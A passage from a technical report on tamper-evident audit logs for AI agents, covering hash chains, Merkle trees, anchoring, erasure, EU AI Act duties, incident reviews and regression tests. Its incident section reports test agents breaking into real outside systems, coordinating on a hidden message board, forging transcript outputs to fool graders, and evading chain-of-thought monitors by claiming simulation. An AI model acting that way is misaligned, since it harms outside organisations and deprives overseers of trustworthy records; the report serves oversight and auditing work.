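The company can remedy both weaknesses by giving the newest hash to someone outside the company at regular intervals. If the company sends the auditor the hash of record 46 at 11:00, any later version of the log must produce that value at record 46. The hash doesn't show the auditor what the records contain.

This is called anchoring. It also exposes an operator who keeps two versions of the log, one for the supplier and one for the insurer, because both can be valid chains but only one can match the anchored hash.

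Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Whom the verifier must trust | What the parties must agree on first |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | Not applicable |
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key | Whose key counts |
| Transparency log (a public log that only grows) | The log's operator | Which log to use |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use |
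| Public blockchain | The blockchain's continued operation | Nothing |

They recommend the blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party, such as when one company's agent gives a task to another's. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain in write-once storage enough. If an auditor has been chosen in advance, as is probably the case for the invoice company, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. They built and tested only the blockchain version, so the comparison rests on reasoning about trust.

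Anchoring doesn't protect entries written since the last anchor. An operator could delay the next anchor while it edits those entries, so the auditor should treat a late hash as a warning. If the company loses its log and every copy, the hash can't restore the records and proves only that a log existed.

### Merkle trees

The auditor can check a hash chain only by going through it in order. Suppose the log has a million records and the auditor holds only the final hash. To prove that record 44 belongs to the log, the company would have to hand over nearly all the later records. At the average record size Shah and Kathrotia measured, those records would total about half a gigabyte, and most of that data would be about other suppliers.

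A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each record, then hashes those values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. With four records, the tree looks like this:

```
                  root = H(A, B)
                /                \
        A = H(a, b)            B = H(c, d)
         /       \              /       \
        a         b            c         d
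    record 41  record 42   record 43  record 44
```

To prove that record 44 is in the tree without revealing records 41 to 43, the company gives the auditor the record and two hashes, *c* and *A*. The auditor hashes the record to get *d*, combines *c* and *d* to get *B*, combines *A* and *B*, and compares the result with the anchored root.

Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a proof for one record among a million takes 20 hashes (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), or 640 bytes with the common SHA-256 function.

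Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the two structures. They chain every event, group the events into batches (in most of their tests, 100 events each), and build a tree for each batch. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, the value they anchor is

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

Each anchored value depends on the one before it, so removing a whole batch leaves a visible gap.

### What the Agent Flight Recorder measured

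They added the layers one at a time and measured each version on 10,000 simulated events. They also tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two, and tested whether the verifier detected it.

| Version | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Second versions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Structured records | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
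| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

Compared with a plain log, the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper's summary gives the increase as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the totals. Both times are tiny next to a tool call that takes a second. About one event in a hundred takes roughly 30 milliseconds, because it closes a batch and the software has to sign the anchor. A production system could do the signing in the background. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

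The chain missed only the log's final entry, which was one of the ten positions, so the 90% depends on the number of positions and isn't a general detection rate. With a hundred positions, the same chain would have scored 99%.

The 100% result for Merkle trees also depends on the test's set-up. Ten thousand events fill exactly 100 batches, so even the final event was in a closed batch. The invoice run produces only 46 transfer records, less than half a batch, and on a quiet Friday they could stay in an open batch until Monday. The harness should also close a batch after a fixed time. The verifier in this test compares each event with the hashes stored when its batch closed, so an intruder who can rewrite both the events and the hashes could defeat the check unless someone outside holds a copy of the hashes.

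To estimate the cost of anchoring, they ran 100 transactions on a test network and assumed typical fees. At one event per second, 100,000 events would cost:

| Events per batch | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

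They also tested how easily an investigator could find particular events. A text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on named fields returned only the relevant one. The researchers chose the searches and planted the failures themselves, and they acknowledge that the gain comes partly from the search method. The result supports structured fields more than hashing, since the version without a hash chain has the same fields.

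Ojewale and colleagues also built a working audit trail as a small Python library. It records training, deployment and human approvals in one chained file, and its verifier reports the first entry that doesn't match. Their work shows that such a library is feasible, but they describe its overhead as modest without giving measurements.

### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects only the entries in a log, so it stays valid even if a call bypasses the harness and leaves no entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their design can reveal a missing batch, but not an event that the recorder never received.

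Records can go missing by accident, for example when the harness crashes or a buffer overflows. Shah and Kathrotia also warn that an attacker may steer the agent onto a route that nobody logs. A company needs several checks because each finds a different kind of gap.

The harness gives each record in a run a sequence number before sending it. If records 43 and 45 arrive without 44, one is missing. The harness has to assign the numbers because a log store that numbered records on arrival would label record 45 as 44 and hide the loss. The last record should include the total number of records, here 46, so that a missing end can be detected. The program that starts the runs should also number them, so that a missing run can be detected.

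A **heartbeat** is a short record that the harness sends at fixed intervals, even when the agent is idle, so that the security team can tell an idle agent from a broken recorder. With one heartbeat a minute and an alert after three misses, the team would learn of a dead connection in about three minutes. Without heartbeats, people can assume that silence is normal, as happened with Wu's broken backups. Each heartbeat should include the latest sequence number, so that the team also notices if heartbeats arrive but other records don't.

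**Reconciliation.** The operator's own software produces both the numbers and the heartbeats, so neither can reveal an event that the operator deliberately left out. To find such omissions, the auditor needs to compare the operator's records with someone else's. The bank's ledger covers payments. The model provider's usage records should show 16 calls for the invoice run, and the mail server's access log should show which emails the agent opened. Network logs can show connections to services from which the auditor can't get records.

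Reconciliation also has gaps. If the agent changed a spreadsheet on its own machine, no other system may have noticed.

Special hardware can close part of this gap. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes. The crew may be honest and careful, but investigators trust the flight recorder more, because its manufacturer sealed it and someone other than the airline controls how it is opened. The computer equivalent of the recorder is a secure part of the processor that measures which software is running and signs the result. An independent party checks the signature.

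Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using this for the gateway that handles tool calls. An auditor could then confirm that the gateway ran the published program rather than a version with logging switched off. They haven't built this, and it wouldn't cover actions that bypass the gateway.

### What to leave out and who may read the rest

In a chained log, the harness has to redact a record before it computes the hash. If someone blacks out a password in record 42 a month later, the chain will break just as it would if someone had forged the record.

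Passwords and access keys should never enter the log, because no auditor needs them. Names, account numbers and email texts are harder to leave out, since an investigation may depend on them. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore split each event into two parts. A short record holds the time, the tool's name and a hash of the full content, and the chain and tree cover only this record. The full content goes in a separate encrypted store. They keep the model's reasoning out of both, partly for privacy and partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

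The short record can hold a keyed hash of identifiers such as account numbers, as in decision d-107. The company should keep the key away from the people who read the log.

Each event's content has its own encryption key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the other 997. The protection is weaker if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, which unlocks every event in it.

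The company should also record who reads the log. Ojewale and colleagues propose adding an entry whenever someone exports records for review. They also warn that logs can be used to watch employees. That is a risk here because the invoice agent's records show what the accounts manager approved and how quickly.

### Erasing data from an append-only log

Suppose a supplier who works alone asks the company to delete her personal data. Removing her records would break the chain, but if the chain covers only short records, the company can delete the content and leave the hashes.

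Copies may survive in backups, so many systems also destroy the encryption key, which makes every copy unreadable. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, deleting only an event's key doesn't work, because the software can recalculate it from the batch's key. They therefore advise destroying or replacing the batch's key material. But their formulas also derive the batch's key from a single master secret. Anyone who still has that secret can recreate the batch's key, and destroying the secret would make the entire archive unreadable.

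Random keys avoid this problem. The company can encrypt each event with a separate random key, then store that key encrypted under a second random key used only for one supplier. To erase a supplier's data, the company destroys that supplier's key. It can still give an auditor the keys for individual events.

The remaining hash can also reveal the deleted content if it was short and predictable, such as "pay supplier 7 $9,400". Someone could hash likely sentences until one matched. The harness can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it and deleting that value along with the content.

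Each erasure should add a new entry to the log with the record's number, the date and the reason, so that an auditor can distinguish a lawful deletion from a lost file. The auditor can still prove that record 42 existed and when, but not what the email said.

Whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure is unsettled. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, the company's retention policy and whether the remaining data could still identify someone. They offer the method as a practical tool but don't claim it satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

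Retention periods can differ by type of record. The company might keep short decision records for several years and full emails for only a few months. But according to Shah and Kathrotia, if text from a run enters the agent's lasting memory, the company must keep the source for as long as the memory exists. Otherwise, no one can trace the memory back to its source. The company can shorten that period by deleting old memories.

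### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The logging duties in the EU AI Act, a 2024 law, apply to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's credit, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Paying supplier invoices isn't a listed purpose, so the accounts department probably has no duties under these articles for an agent that does this. The company would have duties under them if it used a similar agent to rank job applicants.

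| Article | Whom it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer | Monitor the system's operation, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

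The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A company that builds its own applicant-ranking agent is both, even if it rents the underlying model.

Under the AI Act, organisations must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that an organisation must keep by law, so the AI Act's minimum may justify refusing a deletion request for six months, after which the organisation would need another reason.

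Article 12 sets out what the logs are for but leaves most of their contents to the provider. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explanation by the German electrical engineering association, the purposes are to detect risks and significant changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after release, and help deployers oversee its use. Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These fields include the start and end of each use, the reference database, and the people who verified the match.

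The article does not require a hash chain or an outside anchor, as Bindschaedler and colleagues also note. A provider could therefore meet the logging duty with a file that its own staff can edit, but that file would be weak evidence in a dispute.

The duties for listed purposes were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. As of October 2026, no company has to comply with the three articles yet.

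### The logging standards

Because the law specifies so little about what records must contain, many companies will rely on technical standards. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1, which refers to it, both concern logging.

According to VDE's December 2025 summary of the drafts, the international one calls for logs of routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The log contents it lists mostly concern errors: the code and severity, the failed operation, any retries, and whether the system escalated the problem. These headings could cover an action refused under a policy or a stop by the agent, but VDE's summary doesn't mention either. The draft also calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs, and doesn't require companies to keep every log indefinitely.

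It is unclear whether ISO has published ISO/IEC 24970. On 5 June 2026, the standard had just reached the final-draft stage, according to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an undated project entry from the German standards body, now cites "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", the format for a published standard, but lists the German version as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an undated catalogue entry, still calls the international text a final draft. A company should check with ISO before citing the standard in a contract.

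The European versions are further behind. Europe plans to adopt the international text on 14 June 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, an entry in an online standards catalogue. The draft of prEN 18229-1 went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as its planned publication date.

That second date matters more to companies in the EU. Once the EU formally accepts a European standard under the AI Act, regulators presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. prEN 18229-1 doesn't have that status yet. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* announces the June 2026 approval of a different standard, on quality management. If the logging standard appears on schedule, providers will have about six months to adapt their systems before the first duties apply, and less if formal acceptance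 takes longer.

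## What the records showed in the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI developers found that agents they were testing had reached the real systems of outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had stored transcripts of such runs, but took between nine days and more than six months to notice what had happened.

An event can be discovered late because nobody recorded it or because nobody examined the record. A developer needs more telemetry in the first case, but in the second it could double its telemetry without detecting anything sooner.

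The dates below come from the developers' own reports and, for the Australian and UK cases, from Bouke's audit of incident reports. Where a source gives only the month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Delay | Public disclosure | Delay since event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | 21 July | 10 days |
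| OpenAI agent, Australian government portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | 24 September | 98 days |
| Claude models, three organisations (earliest event) | April | 24 July | 85–114 days | 30 July | 91–120 days |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, third parties | January | August | 182–242 days | 9 September | 221–251 days |
| Agents in UK AI Security Institute tests | July | Not known | Not known | August | 1–61 days |

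The length of each delay depends on the event it is measured from. The nine days for Hugging Face start when its servers first gave internal data to an OpenAI agent. An OpenAI agent had first posted a message for other agents on 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. OpenAI first disclosed the agents' message board on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026), 85 days after that post.

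### The alerts before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could download software packages from a shared internal server. They used that server to leave each other messages, and some of them broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

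OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes what its staff and monitoring tools had seen by then, and what they saw afterwards.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
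| 5 July | After the package server crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Missing data can't explain the first three rows. Monitoring tools raised alerts, people investigated, and by 27 June responders knew about the message board. Yet according to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the incident response leaders did not know about the board or how much the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". Failing to act is a separate problem from missing or unread data, because someone had read the record and misjudged it.

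Unread data is a better explanation for the days after 8 July, when agents got back onto the internet. The agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought, but OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs like these. Gaps in telemetry may also have contributed. OpenAI has since begun to set a common monitoring baseline for its research systems, which suggests that coverage had been uneven.

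Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, which may have been an early warning, because an agent got through about 35 hours later. OpenAI doesn't say who made the failed attempts. The server answered them with HTTP 400, the code for a malformed request, which an analyst could easily take for an ordinary fault. The detection rule proposed earlier for a denial followed by another route would probably have missed the connection too, because it only links attempts within a run and its continuations. A rule could catch this pattern only if it grouped attempts by server, whichever run made them.

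Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, cut off access on 13 July and published a notice on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating the alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. It warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies had to compare records to establish the link between the incidents.

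Most of this account of who knew what rests on OpenAI's word. The outside investigators it invited did not examine its response.

### What outside investigators could reconstruct

Those investigators came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three of them spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought.

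The records showed that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Investigators identified the agent that started the main board and traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and their likely motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

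To measure how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points. Few incident reports include such an estimate. This is the reconciliation method described earlier, applied to two records inside one company.

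Some of the missing activity was lost when containers, the isolated environments in which agents run commands, were reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed its recent steps from the transcript, but messages it had already posted stayed on the board. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

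The transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had made the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". Write isolation and hash chains can't prevent this, because the output was false before it was stored or hashed. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring program. METR found only small, obvious trials, but notes that subtler ones would be harder to find.

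OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but METR found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if those transcripts came from a different log. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report when it published its own, so it couldn't comment on the difference.

The record of the message board may also be unreliable. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the systems that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed old messages, because it saw no successful attempt and little reason to try, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check. A copy made before 19 July, with its hash stored outside the company, would have shown whether old messages had been changed.

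Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free. Those agents made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed them.

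METR couldn't find out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. It couldn't run new tests on the internal research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. The agreed scope excluded the events of May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report notes otherwise.

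### Transcripts that Anthropic had not examined

Anthropic's case is the clearest example of unread data. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, in six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, so evidence of it had been in storage for about three months or more before the search.

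Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledges that it or Irregular, the company that built the tests, could have checked the connection beforehand, watched the logs in real time, or reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had detected the intrusion. As part of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the upload, so outsiders can't calculate how long Anthropic took to notice.

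The search also missed an incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them, so the 141,006 runs Anthropic searched did not include all the relevant ones. In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent METR investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident in the overlooked set, the January one in which Claude Opus 4.6 had tried and failed to abort its task.

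Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute, nonstop, would need more than 17 years, so a review on this scale has to rely on software. Such a review can still miss an incident that leaves none of the signs the first scan looks for.

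Anthropic's account of what Claude did stayed much the same between July and September, but its explanation changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had said in its reasoning that the systems were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic could run this test only because it had kept the whole transcript, including what the model saw before each action.

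### The Australian portal and the UK tests

The public record of the other two cases is much less detailed. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent in an evaluation reached an Australian government statistics portal. OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and disclosed it to the public 44 days after that, on 24 September.

OpenAI detected the June event three weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, while it was reviewing past runs. That timing is consistent with the data having gone unread, since OpenAI could find the event in its own records only if it had kept them. But Bouke doesn't say what led OpenAI to the event, and it may have been a tip from outside. His audit lists as unknown whether the task was feasible, whether the agent tried to stop and whether it acted alone. He also cites an article in The Record whose headline reports growing doubts that an OpenAI agent had hacked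 an Australian Medicare portal, so the nature of the access is also in dispute.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in July and reported it in August. According to Bouke, several agents were involved, they acted against real people and organisations, and they did not stop. He gives no detection date, so readers cannot tell from his audit whether the data was missing or unread. He quotes the institute's explanation that a faulty prompt made the agent wrongly believe the task had no solution. An investigator would therefore need the exact prompt as well as the list of actions.

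### Bouke's audit of 22 incident reports

Bouke looked for the same few facts in 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, an agent caused an effect outside its authorisation. Only one happened in ordinary deployment. The rest came from evaluations, training and internal tests, where developers often switch off the safeguards that customers get.

| Question | What the reports state | Number of reports |
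|---|---|---|
| Did the agent stop? | It continued | 13 |
| | Nothing about stopping | 5 |
| | It stopped, tried to stop or escalated | 4 |
| Could it have done the task within its authorisation? | No | 6 |
| | Unclear | 9 |
| | Yes, or another answer | 7 |

An agent that stops before it does any harm rarely becomes the subject of an incident report. The 13 reports therefore leave out most of the good outcomes, and they don't show that agents in general continue 59% of the time.

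The counts also make the answers on feasibility look more certain than they are. When a second reader answered the same questions, the two readers agreed on feasibility in only 55% of the reports and on stopping in 77%. Bouke counts the UK case among the six impossible tasks, although the explanation he quotes implies that the agent was wrong to think the task was impossible.

It is still useful to record whether a task is feasible, as OpenAI's figures show. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A developer that knew which tasks were unsolved could have watched the runs on them more closely.

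In the most encouraging entry, Google's Gemini broke into three real targets during tests that Irregular ran, and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. Bouke treats these as safe stops, but his own table records an out-of-scope effect, so under his definition they belong with the stops that come after harm, like that of Anthropic's research model. Three cases are also a small sample. If Gemini stopped only 40% of the time in such situations, it would still stop all three times with a probability of about 6%. Bouke could read the original report only in part or through another source, so the details need checking.

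None of the reports gives the number of out-of-scope attempts that came before the successful one, or the number that a control blocked, so readers can't tell whether an agent succeeded on its first attempt or its five-hundredth. OpenAI mentions various failed attempts but gives no total. Similarly, if the invoice company wrote a report only when money reached the wrong account, its reports would never include the refused change of payee.

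Most reports on incidents in evaluations also leave out the detection date. The delays in the table at the start of this section come from the few cases with a published detection date, and the unpublished delays could be shorter or longer.

### What the developers changed in their monitoring

OpenAI's changes address all three problems. To fill gaps in its data, it is adding the common monitoring baseline and sensors on the machines that run agents. To get more of the data read, it is extending automatic monitoring of chains of thought and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It has also begun to plant tripwires and run automatic probes that test whether its controls still work.

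The rule for acting on alerts may matter most. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the activity was real, but the run continued. Under the new rule, an alert that paged them would have led to a pause. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and is defining who has authority to stop them.

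OpenAI says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because these agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, but OpenAI built the current system knowing what it had missed. The alert would have come after the warnings of May, 27 June and 5 July, so its value would have depended on how staff responded.

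Anthropic has expanded its monitoring of evaluation transcripts and set requirements for partners that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It also tested its new monitors on the known incidents. The live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The offline monitors, which read chains of thought after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly claimed that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

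## Turning a known failure into a regression test

After a company fixes the cause of an incident, a later change to the model, the prompt or a policy may undo the fix. A regression test repeats the conditions of the failure and checks that it hasn't come back.

The invoice agent stopped properly, but suppose the company installs version 13, which receives a similar email about supplier 7. The policy again denies `change_payee`, but it has no rule about bank details for `update_supplier`, a tool meant for correcting addresses. This time the agent uses that tool to write the new account number into the supplier's record, then pays $9,400 to that account.

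### Finding the step that caused it

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 23 to 31 hours each labelling the runs, looking for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Language models doing the same job correctly named the responsible agent at best 53.5% of the time, and the exact step at best 14.2% of the time.

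Newer models and methods do better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the three original prompting methods with 2026 models, and the best found the faulty step in 37.5% of the Who&When failures. DeFA's own method reached 52.7%. It maps which steps used the output of earlier steps, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method identified step 16 as the error, which matched the human label.

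The method scored 80.3% on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but the benchmark's makers created these failures by injecting one error into each successful run, according to *ReCast* (2026). Such errors can be easy to detect. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the others. It found the faulty step in 95–100% of runs from two of the benchmark's agent systems. In Deng and colleagues' tests, even the simplest 2025 prompt scored about 70% on Who&When Pro, compared with at most 18% on Who&When. The easier benchmark therefore probably explains much of the method's higher score.

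Better records also make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model investigate 220 failures with full traces, and it identified the right step in about 30% of them. Without the inputs to each step, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default, accuracy fell to 19%. Giving the model full traces and also letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised accuracy only slightly, to 33.3%. Shah and Kathrotia got far better results with their transfer records, but they tested them on faults they had designed themselves.

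In most of these studies, the right answer is a label that someone assigned after reading the run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the turning point instead. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in a failed run and counted how often it succeeded. If 60% of restarts succeed after step 11 and only 10% after step 12, step 12 probably contributed most to the failure.

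Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, read 47 failed runs, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most. The chance of success didn't fall at all at about two thirds of the steps they named. A human engineer also labelled some of the runs, and the researchers checked 10 of those labels and found no drop at 5 of the labelled steps. The measured drops are uncertain because only 13 of the 47 runs had at least 32 restarts on each side of the drop. The method needed an average of 331 restarts for each failed run.

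Some failed runs contain no action that made the goal unreachable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) searched 596 failed customer-service runs for such an action and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. The agents succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, so stronger agents may fail in other ways.

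A regression test only has to start before the agent's mistake, so the developer doesn't need to find the exact step where it happened. Starting too early uses more model calls and may make the failure appear less often, but if the test starts too late, the agent has already made the mistake. A developer who is unsure should therefore start earlier. In the invoice failure, the agent went wrong when it called `update_supplier`, but the test should start before the agent reads the email, because a test that started after the refusal could never show an agent asking the accounts manager straight away.

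### Capturing the starting state

The test needs everything that could affect the agent's next step. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the conversation, the agent's state, the state of its tools, the simulated user's context and the random seed. For the invoice agent, the tools' state includes the supplier database, the mailbox, the payments already made and any recorded approvals. The company should also save the policy revision, the agent's long-term memory and the date the agent saw.

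If nobody saved a snapshot, the developer can try to rebuild one by repeating the recorded tool calls in a clean copy of the environment. Shen and colleagues did this for 94 runs, comparing each new result with the recorded one after masking harmless differences such as times. They reproduced 70 of the runs exactly and dropped the rest.

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) had only traces from which to rebuild users' original files. AI agents restored the files visible in the trace, filled in missing ones, and removed anything the original agent had added. The researchers then replayed the recorded tool calls, and a model scored how closely each result matched the original, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.92, and human reviewers accepted 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces.

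An average score can be high despite the one error that matters. If 14 of the invoice agent's 15 tool calls match perfectly and the lookup of supplier 7's account doesn't match at all, the average is still 0.93. A regression test should require an exact match on every fact that the failure depends on.

The saved state may also contain personal data. The company can replace real names and account numbers with invented ones, as long as it does so consistently and the account in the email still differs from the one on file.

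### Replaying recorded results or simulating the tools

The test must not send real money, so it needs a substitute for the payment service. The easiest option is to replay recorded results.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. During replay, the developer chooses which of these return their recorded results and which run again with the current code. For the invoice failure, the test can return the model's recorded request for `update_supplier` and run the policy check live. The test passes if the policy now denies the request. It makes no model calls and takes milliseconds, so the company can run it after every code change.

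They tried this on six small incidents, including an invoice sent in the wrong currency and a payment to a substituted account. In all six, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. A test that replayed everything failed on both versions, because it kept returning the recorded unsafe result without running the tool.

The tests caught 51 of 192 small changes made to the corrected tools. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through, but no test built from those recordings could have caught 110 of them. Each recording tests only one input. For example, the invoice recording can't show whether the new rule also covers a second field that holds an account number.

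Scripted models replaced real ones in all six incidents, so the results concern the code around the model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) also uses scripted replies, which can force a behaviour that a real model might show only occasionally. A test has to call the real model to show whether version 14 would look for another route after a refusal.

A test that runs a live model against recorded tool results breaks when the agent takes a new path. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) return an error when an agent makes a call with no recorded counterpart. They acknowledge that a truly new route therefore counts as a failure, but accept this so that every model faces the same conditions. Version 14 might then fail for being more careful than version 13, for example if it looked up supplier 7's phone number so that the accounts manager could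 ring them.

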